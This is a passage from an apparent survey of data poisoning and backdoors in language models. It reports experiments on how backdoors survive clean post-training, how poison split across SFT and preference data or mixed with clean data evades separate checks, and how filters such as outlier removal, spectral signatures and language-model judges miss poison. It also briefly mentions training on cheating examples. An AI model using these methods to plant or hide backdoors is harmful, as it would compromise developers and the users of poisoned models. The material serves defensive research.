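The previous section covered Hu and colleagues' results with few poisoned documents. Their main experiment used a poison rate of 0.1%. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. This post-training used only clean data. It consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a command line, then DPO on 9,369 pairs of responses, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that a program could score. They repeated everything with three seeds.

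The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that some users' requests would contain anyway, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. They tested each on about 1,000 new prompts, again counting a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts contained the command.

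The table shows the results for the naturally occurring trigger, averaged over the seeds.

| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range across seeds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

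The backdoor's success rate jumped after SFT, although the SFT data were clean. Hu and colleagues explain that the base models had not yet learned the conversation format, so they could not display the behavior they had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have seen the backdoor work on 3% of prompts, but after SFT it worked on about half. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the rate little. The DPO data concerned harmful requests, which have little in common with the backdoor's inputs.

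The rare trigger was much weaker. After all the stages, it worked on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts, in order of model size. All these figures come from the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. With the other style, the natural trigger worked on 3.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model instead of 92.7%, so a developer who tests one kind of poison learns little about the others.

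Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The clean models never produced it. The poisoned models' scores on general benchmarks were within a point of the clean models' scores.

### Reading a score that allows 32 attempts

Allowing 32 attempts suits a threat in which an agent meets the trigger many times and one success is enough. It also makes the numbers look larger, since a backdoor that works on 2% of attempts would score 48% if the attempts are independent. Hu and colleagues also report the rate for single attempts, which was 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% for the three sizes at the end of training.

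The two measures together show that the backdoor works much more reliably on some prompts than on others. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a single-attempt rate of 10.9% would give a 32-attempt score of about 98%, but the actual score was 51.9%. Differences between seeds explain only part of this gap. A tester with a fixed number of samples should therefore spread them over many prompts before repeating any, since a thousand attempts at one resistant prompt would not reveal the backdoor.

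### Backdoors in downloaded models

An agent's developer may start from someone else's model, which may already be poisoned. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested how much of an inherited backdoor clean training removes. They fine-tuned three coding models until the trigger produced a malicious command every time. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

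| Model size | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. The clean SFT examples were the same kind of programming task as the backdoor's inputs, which may be why SFT was so effective. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 test cases, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to a single case.

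The trigger's position also mattered. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the task, the backdoor worked in only 2% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT. With the trigger in the same position, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though chance could explain that rise. A developer who tested the trigger in only one position could still misjudge how much of the backdoor remained.

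### Small amounts of poison in two stages

Post-training data often come from several suppliers, and a developer may check each supplier's data separately. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how separate checks can fail, using four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights and a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests.

The SFT set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time after SFT. Clean preference training, with either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then reduced the trigger's success rate to near zero in every model. A developer who stopped there would conclude that preference training had removed the problem.

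Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned the preference data too, using the same trigger. The table gives their DPO results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The SFT percentages are shares of the refusals, and the DPO percentages are shares of the preference pairs.

| Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
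| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages in the second and third rows refer to datasets of different sizes, so they do not add up to a real total, although the paper describes the rows as two ways of allocating the same 1.5% of poisoned data. Poisoned DPO data also worked well on its own, so combining it with poisoned SFT data was only modestly better.

The RLHF results are more worrying. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals or 5% of the preference data failed when the other dataset was clean. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

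An invented example shows how two failures can add up to a success. Suppose a score s determines how likely the model is to obey a harmful request with the trigger, through the formula

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A clean model has a score of −12, so it almost never obeys. SFT poison raises the score to 4, a probability of 98%, and clean preference training then lowers it to −7, or 0.09%. A tester would probably see no difference between this model and a clean one in a few hundred samples. If poisoned preference data added 7 to whatever the score would otherwise be, the model with the hidden backdoor would go from −7 to 0, a probability of 50%, while the clean one would go from −12 to −5, or 0.7%.

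Sanderson and colleagues found two limits on this effect. A clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned RLHF suppressed the backdoor so much that the later poison could not restore it. When two attackers used different triggers, the attack from the later stage had the stronger effect. In the DPO version of that test, a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers, scored the answers 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's.

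### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Even within one stage, testing a dataset by itself can give a false negative. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the instruction, in reply to prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name and never otherwise.

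Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were.

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on regression. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with German. Suppose it gives the task a weight of u and the name a weight of v, and that the task is three times as prominent. Fitting the poisoned data requires

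3u + v = 1

A penalty on large weights favours the solution with the smallest u² + v², which is u = 0.3 for the task and v = 0.1 for the name. Because the name's weight is so small, using the name in an unrelated question has little effect. In the clean lists, the task without the name is not paired with German, which forces u to 0 and raises v to 1.

The same thing happened with other behaviours. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, with a system prompt that asked it to pass a grading script by any means. Training on these examples alone left the rate of harmful answers under that prompt at 6.7%, about the same as before. When the cheating examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean examples, the rate was 15.7%.

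This is consistent with the finding that clean data weaken a backdoor, because the clean data were used at different times. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in the same training run, so the model learned what the trigger means from the contrast between them. In the experiments on survival, the clean data came afterwards, when no poisoned examples remained to reinforce the trigger.

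### What to test, and when

A common way to check data is to start with a clean pipeline, add one suspect dataset and see what changes. Both poisoned datasets in the RLHF experiment would have passed this check, as would the 5,000 number lists. Testing every combination of datasets would catch such cases but soon requires too many training runs to be practical, because ten datasets have 1,024 combinations.

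It makes more sense to start with the full mixture the developer plans to use and remove one dataset at a time. If two datasets produce the behaviour together, removing either one makes it disappear or become much weaker, so the developer has reason to suspect both. For ten datasets, this takes eleven training runs. The method can miss two datasets that each teach the behaviour independently, because removing one leaves the other. To catch these, the developer would have to remove datasets in groups.

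Checking whether a backdoor survives later training requires detecting it, which is difficult if nobody knows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poison rates. Because the developers know the triggers, they can measure each backdoor after every training stage and learn how much their pipeline removes. The result would apply only to similar behaviours, so a developer worried about both false beliefs and malicious commands would need to plant a harmless version of each.

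Developers should also keep a copy of the model from the end of each training stage and, where practical, a matching copy trained on clean data. If the final model doesn't show the poisoned behaviour, they cannot tell without the earlier copies whether it never learned the behaviour or later training suppressed it. Suppressed behaviour matters more if the developer or a customer will fine-tune the model again on someone else's data.

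### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In Hu and colleagues' agents, the backdoor worked more often in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they tested whether planted comments could affect models they trained. Their poison favoured one company or product over a competitor and used no trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, then applied clean SFT. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

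The table shows how far 0.1% poison raised that figure above a clean model's.

| Model size | Increase before SFT (points) | Increase after SFT (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the base models picked up the preference about equally strongly, but the larger ones lost more of it in SFT. The test used 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of names, so the smallest effects are hard to distinguish from zero, and the general decline with model size is clearer than any single figure. With a hundred times less poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still showed almost the same increase after SFT, 2.3 points.

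Fine-tuning experiments mostly suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models learned more from poison that taught them to answer harmful questions (p = 0.001) and from poison that biased them against a politician (p = 0.022). For a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code in a certain year, the trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129). Gemma 2, one of the eight model families, showed the reverse trend. These results measure how readily a model learns from poison, not how much it keeps after clean training.

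The table puts the evidence on size side by side.

| Study | Model sizes | What the researchers measured | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | Backdoor success after all stages | Larger models more affected |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065–1.3 billion | Preference kept after SFT | Larger models less affected |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5–72 billion | Learning from poisoned fine-tuning data | Larger models usually more affected |
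| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7–8 billion | Backdoor success with poisoned SFT and RLHF | Smallest model resistant |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3–30 billion | Backdoor kept after clean training | No steady trend |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | Four behaviours after SFT and DPO | Larger models leaked more prompts; otherwise no clear pattern |

The model sizes in the agent study and the preference study overlap, so size alone does not explain why their results conflict. At least four other differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

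Clean data may counteract the preference but not the command, because the preference is a broad tendency and the command is a rule that rarely applies. A larger model may also learn the neutral style of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data more thoroughly.

Graf and colleagues measured how much of an already visible preference SFT removed. In the agent study, SFT also gave the models the ability to show the backdoor, so the final figure combines how well they learned the backdoor, how much of it they kept and how well they could use it.

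Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, including 100 million tokens of poison. The smallest model therefore saw 167 training tokens per weight and the largest saw 25. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to weights constant, so their largest model saw 20 times as much clean text and 20 times as much poison as their smallest. Their poison was 40 short exchanges repeated thousands of times, while Hu and colleagues used a wide range of documents.

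**Measure.** An agent succeeds only if it writes out a complete command, and larger models are generally better at such tasks. Comparing the probabilities of two ready-made answers doesn't require that skill. The 32-attempt score cannot be the whole explanation, because the single-attempt rate also rose with model size.

The planted behaviour alone does not determine whether the effect survives either. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences at a rate of 0.1% and compared the probabilities of answers, yet the bias survived in models of up to 7 billion weights, and model size had no clear effect. Like Hu and colleagues, they gave every model 100 billion tokens. The data schedule is therefore a plausible cause of the decline that Graf and colleagues found, although the two studies also used different SFT data.

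### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary them within one family of models. They could train four sizes, each under two data schedules, one with the same number of tokens for every size and one with tokens in proportion to size. Every poisoned model would get the same number of poisoned documents, containing harmless versions of both behaviours: a fixed command after a trigger and a preference between two unimportant products. All the models would then go through identical clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. With three seeds and a clean counterpart for each poisoned model, that comes to

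4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 pretraining runs

After every stage, the researchers would measure how often the model produced each behaviour and how much probability it assigned to that behaviour relative to a normal response. The second measure works even on a base model that cannot yet hold a conversation, so it would show how much each model had learned before SFT. The drop after each stage would show how much of that learning remained.

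If the behaviour is the cause, the command should survive better in larger models and the preference should survive less well, under both schedules. If the data schedule is the cause, changing it should change the trend for the same behaviour. If the measure is the cause, the two measures should give opposite trends in the same models. A mixed result is quite possible, but it would still show which trend applies to a given developer's pipeline.

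Researchers could take a first step without any new pretraining. Zhang and colleagues said they planned to release 105 models, covering seven poisoning set-ups at five sizes, saved after each of three training stages. Applying both measures to those models would test how the behaviour and the choice of measure affect the results. It would not test the effect of the data schedule, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

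## Checking and filtering data before training

Testing a trained model for poison is slow and expensive, so developers also try to keep poison out of the training data. They can limit who can change the data and when, which works even if nobody can tell a poisoned document from a clean one. They can also run filters designed to detect poisoned documents.

### Controlling where the data comes from

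Dataset maintainers can publish a hash of each image, a short code that reveals whether the file has changed. Downloaders who check the hashes can reject images swapped by someone who bought an expired domain. They also have to reject images that a website has only resized or recompressed, so the usable dataset shrinks over time. Checking them doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer computed the hashes.

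A digital signature shows who approved a file. The maintainer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If every change to a dataset needs a signed entry in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, an insider can still add poison but cannot easily hide it. The developer can also hash the whole dataset after the last check and again when training starts. If the two hashes differ, someone changed the data in between, and the access log shows who could have done it.

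For wikis, the main control is to make the timing of snapshots harder to exploit. If the software copied each page at a random moment in a 24-hour period, a malicious edit that lasted ten minutes would have only a 0.7% chance (10 in 1,440) of getting into the snapshot. Holding back the snapshot until editors have reviewed recent changes helps more, although they may miss a subtle edit.

A developer who crawls the web can get some of the same protection by comparing crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new comments appeared between one crawl and the next. They also suggest extracting comments separately from the main text, so developers can drop them or filter them more strictly, and giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account. These proposals have not been tested, and dropping all comments would remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

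Limits on how much each source can supply should include a maximum number of documents as well as a percentage. In a collection of 100 million documents, a cap of 0.001% per source allows 1,000 from each, four times the 250 that planted a backdoor in pretraining. With a cap of ten documents, an attacker would need 25 sources to reach 250. Neither cap does much to stop poisoning through comments if each website counts as a source, because an attacker can leave one comment on each of thousands of sites.

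It also helps to store trusted and untrusted data separately and record the source of every item. The developer can then take validation data only from the trusted part and, if a source turns out to be bad, can find everything it supplied. Text that a model writes from untrusted documents belongs with the untrusted data.

### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends most of these controls. The US National Security Agency published it with partners including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

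The table sets the main recommendations beside what could still get past them.

| Risk | What the agencies recommend | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Content changes after a maintainer lists it | Publish hashes, discard files that don't match, and recheck the links regularly | Content that was bad when the maintainer hashed it |
| Edits just before a snapshot | Randomise the order of copying, or freeze edits until someone reviews them | Subtle edits that look valid to reviewers |
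| Tampering with stored data | Keep a signed, append-only record, and stop training if the database fails its certificate check | Changes by someone with authority to sign |
| Poisoned pages in a web crawl | Trust an item only if it appears on many websites | Text that an attacker has posted on many websites |
| Poison in someone else's dataset or model | Ask the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data | Poison that the supplier has not found |

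The advice on web crawls works best against an attacker who controls only a few domains. It could backfire if automated comments make one false claim appear on thousands of sites. It also conflicts with deduplication, which removes repeated text. The agencies call filtering foundation-model data "a best-effort endeavor" and recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid using it for now.

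In May 2025, the agencies also recommended adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. That advice now looks weaker, because Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments later that year showed that extra clean data may do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Extra clean data could still help against a broad bias.

The agencies also treat gradual changes in a model's performance as a likely sign that the world has changed, and abrupt ones as a likely sign of an attack. But a patient attacker could also cause a gradual change, as Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006, so a slow decline is a reason to check the newest data sources before retraining on more data from them.

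### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to deal with poisoning. These systems must have cybersecurity measures suited to their risks, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attempts to manipulate the training data (European Commission, *Article 15*).

As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply. The EU postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2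 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Article 15 does not name particular controls or specify how much poisoned data is acceptable. A provider would therefore have to argue that its measures were appropriate, which is easier with dated records of sources, hashes and filter tests.

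### Rejecting items that make a model worse

The most direct filter measures the harm that an item does. The developer trains a model on trusted data T, trains another after adding a candidate item z, and compares their errors on a trusted validation set:

harm(z) = error of A(T with z) − error of A(T)

If the harm is above a cut-off, the developer rejects the item. Nelson and colleagues tested single emails this way. Their targeted attack got past the test because the validation data contained nothing like the inputs the attack affected, and a backdoor would get past it for the same reason.

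The method is also far too slow for large datasets. Checking 100 million documents one at a time would take 100 million training runs, and one document would change a large model too little to measure. Developers can instead test a whole source at once, as in the matched runs described earlier, or estimate the harm with influence functions, which are often inaccurate for neural networks.

### Removing outliers

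An outlier filter looks for unusual items and does not need a validation set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on classifiers with two classes. Each computes a score for every item from the whole dataset, removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. The scores were:

- the distance from the class average
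- the distance from the class average along the line that joins the two averages
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- the distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The earlier example with ten poisoned points at 110 shows how the simplest score works. The poison moves the average of class A from 0 to 10. The poisoned points are then 100 away from the average, while the clean ones are about 10 away. Dropping the ten farthest points removes all the poison and returns the average to about 0. Dropping only the five farthest leaves five poisoned points and an average of about 5.2, so the result depends on how much poison the developer expects.

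Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade these filters. They added three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and ran each filter separately. The error of a linear support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The filters removed more data than the attacker had added, but they left too many of the poisoned examples in place.

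Filters that remove unusual examples, or those the model fits worst, suit accidental errors, which occur independently of each other. An attacker can plan the poisoned examples together so that none looks unusual. Poisoned examples may also have a low loss once the model has trained on them, so removing the examples with the highest loss is not a reliable defence.

The attackers in these experiments had the advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training method, and of attacking linear models, which are easier to analyse than deep networks. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. An outlier filter is therefore worth running against careless attackers, but the data can still be poisoned even if the filter flags few items.

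### Spectral signatures

Some poisoned data looks ordinary in raw form but stands out in a network's features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned pictures. A picture with a trigger and a false label has little in common with the other pictures in its class, so the network learns to rely on the trigger, and the network's features amplify the trigger.

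The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, let hᵢ be the list of features that a late layer of the network computes for picture i, and let h̄ be the average of these lists. The developer subtracts h̄ from every hᵢ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M. The next step is to find the direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, that maximises

Σ ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

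This is the direction in which the features vary most. Mathematicians call it the top right singular vector of M, and standard software can compute it. Each picture then gets the score

scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

If the developer thinks a class contains at most k poisoned pictures, the method removes the 1.5 × k pictures with the highest scores from that class. After the method has filtered every class, the developer trains a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures.

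To see why the poison gets high scores, let ε be the poison rate within the class and Δ the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean pictures. If both groups have the same spread, the variance along any direction u of length 1 is

variance within each group + ε(1 − ε)(Δ · u)²

The second term is largest when u points from one group's average to the other's. Suppose 5% of the pictures are poisoned, the variance within each group is 1 in every direction, and the averages are 12 apart. Along the line between them, the total variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 7.84. At right angles to it, the variance is 1, so v points along the line. The overall average is 0.6 from the clean average and 11.4 from the poisoned one. A typical poisoned picture therefore scores about 130, while a picture at the clean average scores 0.36.

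Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. At a poison rate of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.1%, they must be 77σ apart, and with 250 poisoned items in 100 million, about 1,550σ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method may work with smaller gaps. The formula still shows that rare poison is harder to find, because it adds so little to the total variance.

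In tests on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 pictures in each class, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The filter removed many of the poisoned pictures, and often all of them. After retraining, the networks gave the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger about as often as a clean network did, with a difference of at most one percentage point. The filter did not work on the raw pixels, even though the trigger always appeared in the same place.

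The filter detects the variation that the poison adds along v. In an attack that added images of planes labelled as birds, the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207, and the length of the average feature list hardly changed, from 78.75 to 78.86.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) applied the method to models that read programs. One direction is not always enough there, because triggers in programs can vary more than a coloured pixel, so the paper combined the scores along the ten directions with the most variation. The method is still in use, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that doesn't square the scores and flags those far above the average. Since v and −v describe the same line, a developer using that version should also check for scores far below the average.

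Using spectral signatures requires training the model twice, which is more practical for classifiers and small fine-tuning sets than for pretraining. Pretraining text also has no classes to examine separately, so the developer would first have to group the documents in some other way.

### Duplicates, quality scores and trained detectors

Deduplication removes repeated items, using hashes to find exact copies and fuzzy matching to find copies with small differences. This limits an attacker who posts the same document many times, but its effect depends on what the software compares. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived. A comment of 37.5 words makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page, so two different articles with the same comment still look like different documents. Comparing paragraphs instead of pages would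 catch repeated comments, but also common phrases and legal notices.

Quality classifiers score each page and discard pages below a threshold. Graf and colleagues tested a classifier from the Dolma 3 pipeline that used a different threshold for each topic. In one simulation, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the threshold. These classifiers are meant to find well-written, useful pages, and one false sentence has little effect on a page's score.

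A developer can also train a detector on known poison. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained four kinds of simple classifier on image features from an existing network. They tested the detectors on 176,200 images and three attacks, and a support vector machine did best. They plan to deal with new attacks by adding more detectors, but someone has to discover each new attack and collect examples of it first.

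### Review by a language model

Language models can evaluate the content of text, while simpler filters only count or measure it. The developer writes a list of criteria, has the model check each example against them, and discards the examples that fail. How well this works depends on whether the problem is visible in a single example.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested data filtering in September 2026 on a set of mathematics questions and answers. They mixed 5,040 clean examples with 100 poisoned ones designed to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. A language model judged each example on relevance, safety, privacy and other criteria. Furukawa and Oprea also tried three text anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the questions, the answers and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the examples after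 removing duplicates.

The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each set-up caught.

| Filter | Questions only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 4.1% |

The table shows that five of the ten set-ups detected no poison, although Furukawa and Oprea write that most of them did not detect any. The judge did no better than chance. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly less than the share in the whole dataset. CVDD did much better on the answers, where 36.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, but it missed more than 60% of the poison.

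DATE found 40% of the poisoned questions, but that was only about two questions out of the 100 it flagged. This implies that only about five different poisoned questions were left after the researchers removed duplicates, so the poison reused a few questions many times. Counting how often each question appeared might have exposed the poison, though some clean datasets also contain several answers to the same question.

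This result comes from one kind of poison in one dataset, whose examples were ordinary and relevant to the task. A language model would probably do better on poison that contains harmful instructions or obvious nonsense. Draganov and colleagues found that filters stopped standard poisoning attacks, but even filters with full information about the researchers' own attack did not consistently remove its effect. They recommend combining filters with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

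### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Even a much better filter would have trouble with pretraining data, because poisoned documents are rare. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 |
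| Clean documents | About 1,000,000 | About 99,000,000 |

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Spending a minute on each flagged document would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 400,000.

The developer could discard all the flagged documents. Losing a random 1% of a large collection would do little harm, but false positives are unlikely to be random. If most of them are in a rare language or an unusual dialect, the model may get noticeably worse for people who use that language or dialect.

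A second filter can make human review more practical. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, running it on the flagged documents leaves about 245 poisoned and 10,000 clean ones, so one in 42 is poisoned. However, two or three poisoned documents that the first filter caught return to the training set, bringing the total there to about five.

Two or three poisoned documents would probably be too few for the backdoor in the pretraining experiment, which failed with 100. But an attacker can respond by adding more. To leave n poisoned documents after a filter with recall r, an attacker needs

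n ÷ (1 − r)

in the data before filtering. The table shows how many remain at different levels of recall.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | 50% recall | 90% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 25,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 250,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents forces an attacker to submit 100 times as many to get the same number through. Based on Graf and colleagues' survival rates, an attacker posting automated comments would need about 650,000 instead of about 6,500. A campaign of that size would be easier for website owners to notice and would leave more repeated text for deduplication to find. The filter would help much less against an insider who can add 25,000 documents as easily as 250.

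The calculation assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching each poisoned document. But documents from one campaign often resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that catches every document from 99 campaigns and none from the hundredth also has an average recall of 99%, but the hundredth attacker gets all 250 documents through. Developers should report recall separately for each type of attack, including types they did not use to build the filter.

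False positives are less of a problem in fine-tuning. With Furukawa and Oprea's 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples, a filter with the same 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate would flag 99 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones. A person could check all of them in an afternoon. The difficulty in their experiment was that even the best detectors missed most of the poisoned examples.

### Rewriting instead of removing

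Developers can also change documents without deciding which are poisoned. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting documents with a language model removed nearly all the crude poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Rewriting may still weaken some of the claims that survive it. The researchers had written the claims as questions and answers, and only 34.3% of the documents kept this format. The format seemed to matter in their separate pretraining tests. After clean fine-tuning, claims with question-and-answer labels still raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's choice by 2.2 percentage points, while claims without labels left no increase. Both effects are small enough to be noise, so confirming that rewriting weakens the claims would require training a model on rewritten poison and measuring the result.

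Rewriting can also multiply a false claim. If a developer makes three versions of each document and the claim survives in 65.3% of them, each planted claim becomes about two copies on average. Deduplication may not catch the copies, because the wording differs. If the developer records the original source with every version, they can count the versions together and remove them all if the source turns out to be poisoned.

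## Training so that bad data has limited effect

Filters miss some poisoned data, so developers can also choose a training method that limits its effect on the model. Some of these methods come with a proof of that limit, which holds only under certain assumptions about the data or the attacker. Others have no proof and have been shown to work only against the attacks that researchers tried.

### Ignoring the examples that fit worst

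Trimmed training fits the model to a share α of the data and ignores the rest:

choose a model f and a subset S, containing a share α of the examples, to minimise Σ loss(f(x), y) over S

Finding the best subset is intractable even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, used an approximation. They trained a model on all the data, kept the share α with the lowest loss, and trained again on those examples. They then ranked the whole dataset by loss under the new model and repeated the process, so an example left out in one round could return in the next. This works if the model fits the clean examples sooner than the bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi saw that pattern early in training in four settings, including CIFAR-10 with 250 backdoored images.

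For linear regression, each round provably at least halves the distance between the current model and the right one, until ordinary noise in the data prevents further progress. The proof requires α to be smaller than the clean share of the data and every large subset of the inputs to contain enough information to determine the model. It also assumes that the attacker can change the answers but not the inputs.

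Most outsiders who add data choose the inputs as well as the labels, and can pick inputs that the damaged model fits easily. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) used an artificial two-class task to test a defence that dropped the examples with the highest loss. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, the error was above 30%, compared with 5.8% on clean data. Like other filters, this defence can also discard rare but clean examples.

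### Robust averages in many dimensions

Each training step follows an average gradient, so a method that protects the average limits how far poison can steer the model. For a single number, the median is a robust substitute for the mean. A gradient has one number for every weight, and taking the median of each number separately works badly. At a poison rate of ε, each median can be off by about ε standard deviations, and over d weights these errors combine to

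ε × √d

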